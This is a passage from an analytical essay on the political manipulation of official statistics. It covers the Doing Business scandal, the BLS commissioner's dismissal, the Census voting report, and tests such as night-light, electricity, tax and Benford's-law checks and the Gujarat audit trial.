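By 2021 Georgieva was head of the IMF. She disagreed with the findings and said she had asked the staff to check the Chinese data, not to falsify them. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the ranking at the time, publicly supported her and complained that the investigators had used only part of what he told them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the report a hatchet job. The IMF's board questioned both Georgieva and the lawyers. In October 2021 it found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she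 had acted improperly, and she kept her post.

The dispute over Georgieva concerns who gave which instruction and does not affect the finding that the data were altered. The Bank's review had corrected China's rank nine months before WilmerHale named anyone. The evidence of personal responsibility is weaker, because "check this again" can be an honest request or an order to change the answer, depending on who asks and on what the staff think will happen if the answer stays the same. The IMF's board was also not a disinterested judge, since it represents largely the same governments as the Bank's.

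The Bank abolished *Doing Business* on the day it released the report. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, and it publishes detailed data and scoring rules so that outsiders can recompute the scores. It gives separate scores for regulation, public services and how efficiently things work in practice, but no overall ranking. Countries can therefore no longer gain by moving up a few places on a single list, which was what made the Chinese data worth altering, but the same governments still own the Bank.

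### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Department of Labor, reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, about half a typical month's gain. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, quotes his explanation that the figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad".

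He offered no evidence, and the revisions have an ordinary explanation. The jobs figures come from a voluntary survey of employers, and the first estimate leaves out the 30 to 40 percent who answer a month or two late. If those employers are doing worse than the rest, the first estimates for May and June will both be too high, so two large revisions in the same direction are not suspicious in themselves. The share of employers who respond at all had fallen from 60 to 43 percent over a decade, which adds to the error. Chance alone can make a month's estimate too high or too low by 136,000 jobs.

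Rigging the report would also have been difficult. The Cato Institute points out that the commissioner does not normally take part in compiling it, that the bureau employs close to 2,000 people, and that its security rules divide the work among separate groups. A plot against the president is unlikely to have begun with healthy first estimates for May and June, which his supporters had quoted in defence of his tariffs.

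There was a more reasonable complaint against the bureau. The Labor Department's inspector general found that the bureau had released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024 and still needed better safeguards (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*). This was a real failure, since traders can profit from seeing a figure early, but it doesn't affect whether the figure is right. A president might also replace the head of an agency because its surveys are getting worse, but Trump accused McEntarfer of falsification, and his budget proposal for the following year would have cut the bureau's funding by 8 percent.

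### A fixed term without tenure

McEntarfer was in the middle of a four-year term set by statute, as the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025) notes. The term gave her little protection, because the commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed" and the statute does not limit the grounds for removal. Lawrence Greenfeld, the justice statistics chief who lost his post in 2005 over a news release, had even less protection because he served at the president's pleasure. The bureau he ran has had only an acting director since August 2023.

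Other American laws protect the statistics better than the official in charge of them. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 and a 2024 rule under it, which specialists call the Trust Regulation, require statistical agencies to produce impartial data, "free from undue influence and the appearance of undue influence". A parent department must let each agency set its own standards of quality and decide what is fit to publish, so the Labor Department may not dictate a jobs figure. But the rules do not give the commissioner tenure, whereas European law now gives the heads of statistical offices some. A president who dislikes a figure can therefore lawfully dismiss her without changing the figure.

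The administration has meanwhile been making other officials easier to dismiss. A new category of federal employment, Schedule Policy/Career, removes job protection from career staff whose work influences policy. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Statistical Association, describes a June 2026 order that applied the category to about 8,000 employees, including statisticians in the White House budget office. The order did not name BLS staff, but Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears that the category will spread to them. She argues that producing numbers that affect policy is not a policy job.

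William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for a year after the dismissal. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticized the BLS, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) describes him as an inflation expert who joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump chose him. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance, along with the research behind it. Groshen welcomed him as the kind of commissioner the bureau used to have.

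So although the Senate could not prevent the dismissal, it did influence the choice of successor, which may have mattered more. In Argentina, where a decree was enough to install a loyalist, the figures changed within days.

### Whether anyone has altered a figure since

Nobody has shown that the BLS falsified any figure after McEntarfer left. The bureau reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026, and a jump in inflation. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published the largest downward revisions since those over which McEntarfer was fired. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), the bureau under Matsumoto reported on 4 December that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also took 78,000 jobs off its estimates for September and October.

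Unwelcome figures don't quite prove that the figures are honest, since the bureau could report a loss of 6,000 jobs when the real loss was 60,000. But once a year the bureau checks its employment survey against the unemployment insurance records that employers file with the states, and a false series would drift away from them. Private companies such as the payroll processor ADP also publish their own estimates, although the Cato Institute cautions that private data often rely partly on official statistics. In Argentina, displaced statisticians and provincial indexes soon exposed the change. Sixteen months after McEntarfer's dismissal, no one inside or outside the BLS has produced similar evidence.

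The dismissal of a chief statistician does not prove that the official figures are false. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed the head of Turkey's statistical agency in January 2022, after it had reported inflation of 36 percent, but the official rate kept rising and averaged about 72 percent that year. That rate may still have been too low, but the dismissal did not make inflation look mild.

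A dismissal can do damage even if nobody falsifies a figure, because the successor knows what happened to the predecessor. In the supervisor model, it raises *L*, the loss the successor expects from an unfavourable report. It also makes honest good news less believable. If the BLS reports a strong month, some readers will now suspect that an official inflated the figures to keep a job.

### A Census Bureau report without authors

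The clearest sign of political influence over published statistics comes from another agency, the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. On 18 August 2026 it released a seven-page report, with no named authors, on voting by people who are not US citizens. Trump said the report proved that more than 24,000 of them had voted illegally in 2020. According to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report* (2026), the bureau's career staff did not do the analysis, and the team that did included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a research organization allied with Trump.

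The study matched a commercial list of voters with federal records and covered more than 128 million voter records. Its count of 24,000 is about one in 5,300 of these. If the federal records wrongly listed just one voter in 5,000 as a noncitizen, perhaps because they had not caught up with a naturalization, the method would find more than 25,000 illegal voters even if there were none. A careful study would therefore estimate its error rate, but this one gave no margin of error. Jared Bernstein, who was President Joe Biden's chief economic adviser, calls the result wholly unreliable in *The Government Report That Made Me Stop Trusting Our Statistical Agencies* (2026). His opposition to Trump is no surprise, but until then he had told people that they could trust the agencies' figures. Stephen Richer, a former Republican election official, writes in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into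 Voter Roll Investigations* (2026) that the bureau had never before studied the eligibility of individual voters in a particular election.

People from outside the career staff published under the bureau's name without having to persuade or coerce the statisticians whose reputation they were using. They bypassed the agencies' layers of insulation, which Bernstein had relied on. They did not publish a falsified census count, and noncitizen voting in 2020 is not a measure of Trump's own performance, but an administration could use the same route to publish a figure on which voters do judge it.

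The day after the release, the Commerce Department revised its policy on scientific integrity. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the new version no longer bans suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. The 2018 law and the Trust Regulation still prohibit such interference, but employees who want to resist it can no longer rely on a departmental rule. In June the department had already forbidden the Census Bureau to protect respondents' privacy by adding random noise to its data. Noise makes figures for small places less exact, so its merits are debatable, but Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines the agencies' legal authority to choose their own methods.

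The revised policy also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates national income. It does not cover the BLS, because the BLS is part of the Labor Department. The administration has proposed moving the BLS to the Commerce Department.

### Fewer staff and fewer answers

A government can also cut a statistical office's budget without interfering in its work. The BLS had 2,321 employees in 2024 and 1,846 in July 2026, a fall of about a fifth. Twelve of its 36 leadership positions were vacant. Adjusted for inflation, its budget is 20 percent smaller than in 2009, a decline that began long before Trump and continued under both parties. Trump asked Congress to cut the budget by 8 percent for 2026, but Congress raised it slightly, which was a cut of about 2 percent after inflation. For 2027 he has asked for a cut of 5.7 percent.

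As a result, the bureau now measures less. In 2025 it began collecting fewer prices for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It is also replacing its monthly figures on job openings in each state with yearly ones. It could not conduct the household survey during a 43-day government shutdown that autumn, so the United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the bureau's history. In November only 64 percent of households answered the survey, a lower share than at the worst point of the pandemic.

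None of this shows that anyone intended to hide information. The staff losses came mainly from cuts across the whole government, and people have been growing less willing to answer surveys for years. Intent matters less here than in a case of falsification, because the same information is lost either way. Underfunding a survey also leads to larger errors and therefore larger revisions, which critics can later cite as evidence of rigging.

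Congress controls appropriations, so it should be a good defender against this kind of pressure, and it refused most of the cuts the president requested for 2026. But an appropriation does not guarantee that anyone spends the money. In March 2025 the Education Department dismissed all but three of the roughly 100 employees of its statistical agency, the National Center for Education Statistics. Congress had appropriated $315 million for the agency's statistics and student assessments that year. By spring 2026 the department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend $154 million of it. The agency had twelve employees in July. Of the 74 studies and data tools that the American Statistical Association tracks, 25 were inactive, including those on school crime and the nation's teachers.

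In August, Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and labour committee, called for a hearing on the lost staff and vacant posts (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*). A hearing can put officials on the record, but it cannot recover employment data for a month when no one surveyed households.

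## Detecting manipulation from the numbers alone

Much of the evidence so far came from people with inside access. Argentina's displaced statisticians knew how the price index had worked before 2007, and Eurostat could question Greek officials and later inspect their accounts. Outsiders usually have only the published figures and any other data that should move with them. Economists and political scientists have used such data to build several tests for manipulation. These tests don't require the suspected government's cooperation, but they are more informative about large groups of figures than about any one office.

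### Reported growth and night lights

Satellite images since 1992 show how bright each part of the world is at night. Economic activity produces light, and a finance ministry cannot edit the images. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) uses them to check reported gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Every government would like to report high growth, but autocracies have fewer courts, journalists and opposition parties that could expose a false figure. In an extreme case, the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census after an unwelcome result.

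The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*. In its basic form, the regression is

ln(GDP) = *c* + *t* + β ln(*L*) + γ*A* + δ*A* ln(*L*) + error.

*L* is a country's average brightness in a given year, and *A* is its degree of autocracy on the scale of Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties. The constant *c* accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as a habit of leaving shop windows lit, and *t* accounts for worldwide changes from year to year, such as a new satellite. When brightness grows by 1 percent, reported GDP grows by about β + δ*A* percent. If autocracies report as honestly as democracies, and brightness tracks growth equally well in both, δ should be zero, but Martinez found that it was positive.

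Suppose that β + δ*A* is 0.40 in a democracy and 0.54 in an autocracy. If lights grow by 10 percent in both countries, the democracy reports growth of 4 percent and the autocracy 5.4 percent. This ratio matches Martinez's estimate that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent of the true rate. The error compounds, so after ten years at these rates the democracy reports total growth of 48 percent and the autocracy 69 percent.

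A positive δ could have innocent causes, so when and where the excess appears matters more than its average size. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (2018), an earlier version of the paper with data up to 2008, Martinez found that the excess was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries, it appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans and grants, and so no longer had a reason to look poor. It appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians estimate largely from the government's own records, but not in private consumption or trade, which surveys and trading partners can partly confirm. An innocent explanation would have to account for all of these patterns.

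The excess was also absent in countries that subscribed to the IMF's stricter standard for publishing data. This suggests that outside standards may help, but countries choose whether to subscribe, and those with honest figures have less to lose by doing so.

### Whether lights track growth equally well everywhere

The test works only if lights have the same relation to real growth in autocracies as in democracies. In *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026) compared lights with local output or income in five countries. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, a place with 1 percent more light had about 1 percent more economic activity. In Indonesia and Kenya, the figure was well below 1 percent. By contrast, *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* found that the relation varied only somewhat with income and structure among emerging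 economies.

Differences of the kind that Fiaschi and colleagues found do not explain Martinez's result. Autocracies are poorer on average, and if poor countries have a weaker relation between lights and output, δ should be negative. Their mathematics raises a more awkward possibility. When lights are a noisy signal of activity, a regression of activity on lights gives too small a slope. If the true slope is μ and noise makes up a share κ of the variation in lights, the estimate is

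μ(1 − κ).

Suppose μ is 0.60 everywhere and every government is honest. If noise is a third of the variation in democracies and a tenth in autocracies, the estimated slopes are 0.40 and 0.54, as in the example above. Noise could well be a larger share in rich, slow-growing democracies, because their lights change less from year to year. This is less likely given Martinez's finding that differences in income level did not explain the result. Noise alone would not obviously produce an excess before elections either, but it could account for part of the 35 percent.

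The satellite data also have flaws. The series that Martinez used measures brightness from 0 to 63, so it cannot register any increase in city centres already at the maximum. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Global South*, corrected for this and for light that spills into neighbouring areas, and joined the old series to a better one that starts in 2012. They found that their corrected series, which runs to 2023, follows local development in poor countries more closely than the old one, though far from perfectly. They also cite studies in which lights distinguish rich places from poor ones but are a poor guide to growth over time, which Martinez needs them to track.

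*Lost in Translation* (2025), a review of how economists use these images, criticizes their reliance on yearly constants to remove differences between satellites. That works only if the differences are random, and the evidence suggests they are not. But the review also finds that the old images suit large areas better than small ones. Martinez compares whole countries, so the criticism applies less to his work than to studies of villages.

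An undated automated re-run of Martinez's code, titled *Martinez (2022)*, produced 0.0216 for a key coefficient that the article reports as 0.022. The re-run checks the calculation but not the data or assumptions. Repeating the analysis with the corrected night-light data would be more informative.

Even a perfect version of the test would only compare autocracies with democracies, which may exaggerate their growth too. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) found that when democracies reported growth about 1 percent above what lights implied, voters' support for the government later rose by about 0.5 percent. Exaggerating growth may have increased support, or voters may have noticed real growth that the satellites missed.

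The average also doesn't show which autocracies overstated their growth. If half of them overstated it by 70 percent and the other half reported honestly, the average would still be 35 percent. Martinez's result is therefore a good reason to doubt a ranking of the world's fastest-growing economies, but a poor basis for correcting any one country's figure.

### Electricity and promotions in China's provinces

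Researchers can avoid comparing whole political systems by comparing a place with itself at different times. In China, provincial officials compete for promotion partly on economic growth, and for many years their own subordinates calculated the growth figures. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that GDP figures were "for reference only". He judged Liaoning province's economy by its electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans.

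Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats*, turned this remark into a test. He reasoned that officials would inflate GDP, which everyone watches, but not the electricity figures, and that they would inflate GDP most when their careers were at stake. So he subtracted electricity growth from reported GDP growth in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, and checked whether the difference was larger in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary.

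In the yearly data, it was larger by about one percentage point, with a standard error about half that size, so the estimate only just passes the usual tests for ruling out chance. Quarterly data, which use electricity production instead of consumption, gave 1.2 to 1.6 points. An extra 1.5 points can turn a middling 10 percent into an impressive 11.5 in a contest for promotion.

Wallace's design is more persuasive than a single suspicious episode. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, China's electricity production was about 10 percent lower than a year before, while official GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent. A slump in heavy industry could explain that gap, though many observers concluded that the government was inflating the GDP figure. Steel and cement plants use so much electricity that a slump in heavy industry can cut power use much more than it cuts GDP. This explanation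 is less plausible for Wallace's results, because heavy industry would have to slump in different provinces in just the years when their leaders changed. Officials might also boost services or construction before a promotion, which would raise real GDP without using much power, but Wallace found that adjusting for those sectors made little difference.

The test cannot identify the motive for manipulation, because several motives would produce the same difference between GDP and electricity. A departing governor may want a promotion, or subordinates may want to flatter him. Wallace also suggests that a province might inflate its growth to attract a strong new leader, or to discourage Beijing from sending a reformer.

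The comparison series can also be false. Around 2000, when the government was closing small coal mines for safety reasons, officials under-reported coal use. Later corrections to those reports made the electricity series jump. An outsider who trusted the energy data would have misread the GDP figures in both periods.

### Rebuilding China's accounts from tax receipts

China's local GDP figures were already under suspicion because, from the mid-2000s, the provincial figures added up to about 5 percent more than the national figure. China's National Bureau of Statistics had been making its own downward adjustments, but these may not have been large enough to make the national figure accurate.

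Hsieh, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, tried to answer this with data on value-added tax, which industrial firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases. Tax offices check each firm's invoices against those of its suppliers and customers. Three quarters of the revenue also went to Beijing, so at the standard rate of 17 percent, a local government that overstated its factories' value added by 100 yuan would lose up to 12.75 yuan.

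The calculation replaces the reported growth of industrial output with the growth of tax revenue from industry. From 2009 to 2016, this revenue grew by about 5.3 percent a year, while official industrial output grew by about 8.7 percent, both before adjusting for inflation. Industry makes up roughly a third of the economy, so correcting the 3.4-point gap lowers estimated total growth by about 1.1 points. Doing the same for wholesale and retail trade brings the reduction to 1.5 points. Lower output also implies less investment, and therefore less construction, which brings the reduction to about 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016.

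The tax-based adjustment assumes that tax revenue stays proportional to output. Revenue fell from 12.9 percent of industrial output in 2007 to 9.3 percent in 2016, and either inflated output or lighter taxation could explain the fall. Hsieh and colleagues start their adjustment in 2010 because a large tax break for investment took effect in 2009, and they argue that later tax changes were too small to matter. Their second method, a statistical model that predicts industrial output from data such as electricity and rail freight, gives a smaller correction. A version of the model without night-time lights or national tax data lowers estimated growth by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the tax-based adjustment to industry.

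The governments of Liaoning and Inner Mongolia later admitted inflating their GDP figures, which allows an unusual check on the tax method. Liaoning's new figure was 22 percent below the previous year's, and Inner Mongolia's was 11 percent below. The tax method had estimated overstatements of 9 percent in Liaoning and 15 percent in Inner Mongolia. It correctly identified both provinces as inflating their figures, but got the size wrong in both and ranked them in the wrong order. The official revisions may be wrong too, since a new leader gains from blaming as much as possible on a disgraced predecessor.

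Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin concluded in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017) that China's national growth was not exaggerated. They used night lights to weight several Chinese indicators, and their combined measure was consistent with growth above the official rate in the years around 2015. Martinez's comparison of regimes also uses night lights, but there they suggest that China exaggerated its growth. The results differ because the researchers make different assumptions about how lights relate to growth.

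*Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, 2016) uses household spending to check China's official growth figures. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as grain, so a fall in that share suggests rising living standards. By this measure, the official figures understated growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s. Tests that use only the average over a long period may miss this kind of smoothing.

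The evidence against the local figures is much stronger than that against the national one. The provincial totals didn't sum to the national figure, and some provinces admitted manipulating theirs. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) found that from 2011 to 2019 local GDP in China exceeded a prediction from lights by about 2.3 percentage points on average. That prediction is based on the relation between lights and China's national GDP, so it cannot test the national figure.

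### Benford's law

Another test needs no second set of data. In many collections of numbers, more figures begin with 1 than with any other digit. According to Benford's law, the share beginning with digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

Growth helps explain this. A town of 10,000 people has to double before its population begins with a 2, but a town of 90,000 has to grow by only a ninth to reach 100,000, which begins with a 1. The law works best for figures that range over several powers of ten. People who invent figures may spread the first digits too evenly, as in the second row of this table for a hypothetical office.

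| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law, percent | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Invented office, percent | 24 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

For each digit, the usual test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the nine results. For honest data that follow the law, the total exceeds 15.5 only one time in twenty. If the office published 200 figures, its total is 6.9 and it passes. If it published 1,000 figures with the same percentages, its total is 34.4 and it fails badly. The test can therefore miss invented figures in a small sample and reject a very large one over a trivial and innocent departure from the law.

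Rauch and colleagues, in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), applied Benford's law to the figures behind the European Union's deficit rules. Among the euro countries, Greece's data fitted it worst. This is weak evidence that the test can detect manipulation, because Greece's misreporting was already widely known and some country has to rank last. Miranda-Zanetti, Delbianco and Tohmé also knew which years to suspect when they examined Argentina's inflation figures in *Tampering with Inflation Data* (2019). They found departures from the law during the years of political control and considered them consistent with tampering.

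False alarms are common. If 27 countries report honest data and each has a one in twenty chance of failing a test, one or two will probably fail. Honest data can also deviate from Benford's law. If a price index rises from 100 to 190 over ten years, every value begins with a 1. In the IMF paper *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (2009), Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor compared the results of such tests with the IMF's ratings of countries' statistics. They concluded that a failed test was not a reliable sign of poor data, because a sudden change in the economy could also cause a failure.

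The law also misses real manipulation. When Greek officials reported an interest payment of €495 million as €45 million, the first digit stayed the same. An office could also cut every genuine entry by 10 percent and pass the test, because data that follow the law still follow it when multiplied by a constant. Even untrained people can invent figures whose first digits roughly follow the law, as students did when Diekmann asked them to make up statistical results for *Not the First Digit!* (2007). Their later digits revealed the fabrication more often. A ministry that knows of the test can check its invented figures in a spreadsheet before publishing them. At most, the law can help an auditor choose which of thousands of entries to look at first.

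### Prices from supermarket websites

The most direct approach is to measure the same thing again. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo used software to record prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He combined the price changes into an index for each country and compared it with official inflation.

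In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index roughly matched both the level and the main movements of official inflation. In Argentina it showed inflation of about 20 percent a year, while the official index showed about 8 percent.

The comparison is convincing because it includes four other countries. Supermarket websites leave out rent, haircuts and bus fares, and their prices may differ from those in small shops. But these faults should have affected all five countries, and only Argentina's official index was far off. Unlike the tests based on lights or first digits, this one identifies a particular statistic and estimates how wrong it is. It does not show who changed the figure or why, so the Argentine prosecutors needed INDEC's weekly readings and witnesses who had been in the office.

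A government can interfere with a rival index of online prices even if its author lives abroad. It can game the index by pressing a few large supermarkets to hold down the prices on their websites, or it can push them to block the programs that collect prices. An index is harder to influence if it draws on many shops and does not disclose which ones, as INDEC's did before 2007.

### How Argentine households read the official figure

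Manipulation misleads people only if they believe the figure. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), studied how Argentines used inflation figures that many of them knew to be false. In a survey experiment, they randomly varied the inflation figure that respondents saw and whether it came from official or private sources, then asked respondents what inflation they expected. Respondents should have adopted the official figure if they trusted the government and ignored it if they considered it worthless.

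A higher official figure raised people's inflation expectations, but they took into account that it was too low. The researchers found the same pattern in how expectations had followed published inflation during the years of manipulation. People also reacted more strongly to news of rising inflation than to news of falling inflation.

Suppose a household believes that the official inflation figure is always about 15 points too low. When it rises from 10 to 12 percent, the household concludes that true inflation has risen from about 25 to 27 percent, so the lie hides very little from it. But if the understatement varies unpredictably between 5 and 25 points, an official 10 percent could mean anything from 15 to 35 percent, and the household learns hardly anything.

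A steady bias therefore misleads an alert public less than an erratic one, but only if people have something to compare the official figure with. Argentines had private estimates, provincial indexes and the prices they saw in their weekly shopping. Few people could correct a false deficit or growth rate in this way, because they can't observe either in everyday life.

### From a suspicious pattern to a guilty office

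Even a good test gives weak evidence against any one office if few offices cheat. If 10 of 100 statistical offices falsify their figures, and a test flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 honest ones, fewer than half of the 17 flagged offices are guilty. Applying a second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors to those 17 would leave about 6 guilty offices and 1 honest one.

In practice, the errors in these checks are often related. If an economy moves from factories to software and banking, electricity use, rail freight and perhaps night-time lights will all grow more slowly than GDP, and an honest statistics office will fail all three tests for the same reason. Tax receipts or household spending would be a better second check alongside electricity use, because they can still rise when electricity use does not.

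An agent who knows the tests will also choose how to cheat accordingly. The tests differ in how hard they are to fake, which is *k* in the earlier worked example. Invented first digits are very easy to get right. Faking electricity figures requires the help of whoever reports them, and false tax receipts cost a province money. To match growth of 5.4 percent instead of 4 in the lights example, a government would have to make the whole country's lights grow by 13.5 percent instead of 10. It would be easier to spread the exaggeration evenly over the years, so that nothing unusual happens before elections or promotions.

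The agent can also withhold the data. Researchers once widely used the detailed records from China's survey of industrial firms. According to Hsieh and colleagues, the National Bureau of Statistics restricted access to those records after 2007, around the time they think its corrections to local figures began to fall short. The restriction left outsiders with less data to check, though its timing doesn't prove that the bureau had anything to hide.

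## Experiments on safeguards: who pays the auditor, who employs the inspector, who holds the sensor

Greece's deficit figures became trustworthy in 2010, but the country got a new statistical office, a new chief statistician and closer Eurostat inspections that same year, so researchers cannot tell from its history which change mattered most. To separate such causes, they need many similar agents who face different measurers at the same time, or agents whose measurer changes suddenly. National governments offer neither, so economists have used Indian factories, Chinese counties and Chinese air monitors to test what happens when the agent no longer pays the auditor, employs the inspector or holds the sensor.

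### An audit market in Gujarat

The western Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Its High Court created the scheme in 1996, after government inspections failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

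The court recognized the conflict of interest and set rules to contain it. Auditing teams must renew their certificates every two years and may audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm must leave a plant after three consecutive years and can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. These rules did little good. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and that a report could reportedly cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the samples whose results they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. The plants sued to end the scheme, arguing that the regulator was ignoring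 the reports, but they lost.

### Four changes at once

With the regulator's agreement, Duflo and colleagues changed the scheme during 2009 and 2010 for a random half of the 473 plants subject to it in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same points.

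In the second year the researchers also paid the auditors for accuracy. If *a* is the auditor's reading of a pollutant, *b* the college's reading and σ the standard deviation of the colleges' readings (a measure of how widely they vary), the auditor's error is

(*a* − *b*)/σ.

If an auditor reports 140, the college finds 200 and σ is 100, the auditor's error is −0.6. The researchers averaged each auditor's water and air errors separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because the errors keep their signs in this formula, an auditor could in principle offset a reading that was too low with another that was too high, which left a small opening for gaming.

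In the supervisor model's terms, drawing lots reduced *L* because auditors no longer lost clients by filing unfavourable reports. The backchecks raised *c*, the expected cost of a false report, and the bonus supplied *s*.

### Honest and dishonest reports from the same firms

The colleges also visited plants that had kept the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles from boilers is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'.

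If the cluster had an honest cause, because plants were saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, the colleges would have found it too. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges did, presumably because writing down a number just under the limit was easier than taking a sample. Some of the false readings therefore helped the auditor but not the plant.

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors under the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the reform removed nearly 70 percent of this error. Some false reporting continued, as auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the colleges.

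In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit at a plant it was randomly assigned to than at a plant that had hired it. The firms apparently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their financial interest. The reform therefore did not work by attracting more honest auditors, or by making auditors richer and so less dependent on clients, since either change would have improved a firm's reports at every plant.

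### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the other plants. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment. The average reading at those plants was 191 and the limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be chance.

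Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of the readings, which fits how the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off electricity or water in fewer than 10 percent of cases, but it did so in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit. An accurate report was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters. Because the improvement was concentrated among the dirtiest readings, the result also depends on a few very high ones. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because the plants in question had been dirty for years. They are probably right, but the evidence for an effect on pollution is weaker than the evidence for an effect on the reports.

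The researchers also tested the more obvious remedy of sending more government inspectors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the trial's funder, gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led the regulator to cite more plants for violations, but it lowered pollution by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The effect of more inspections (0.1) may not really differ from the effect of better audits (0.11 to 0.21), so these results don't show that better audits work and more inspections don't.

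### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have required more plants than the two regions had.

Some parts of the reform would probably do little alone. If the regulator raised the fee without backchecks, auditors could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If it added backchecks but let plants choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. If it assigned auditors at random but left the fee at the market price, an honest auditor would lose money on every visit. These are arguments rather than findings, though the study's evidence on the old market makes them plausible.

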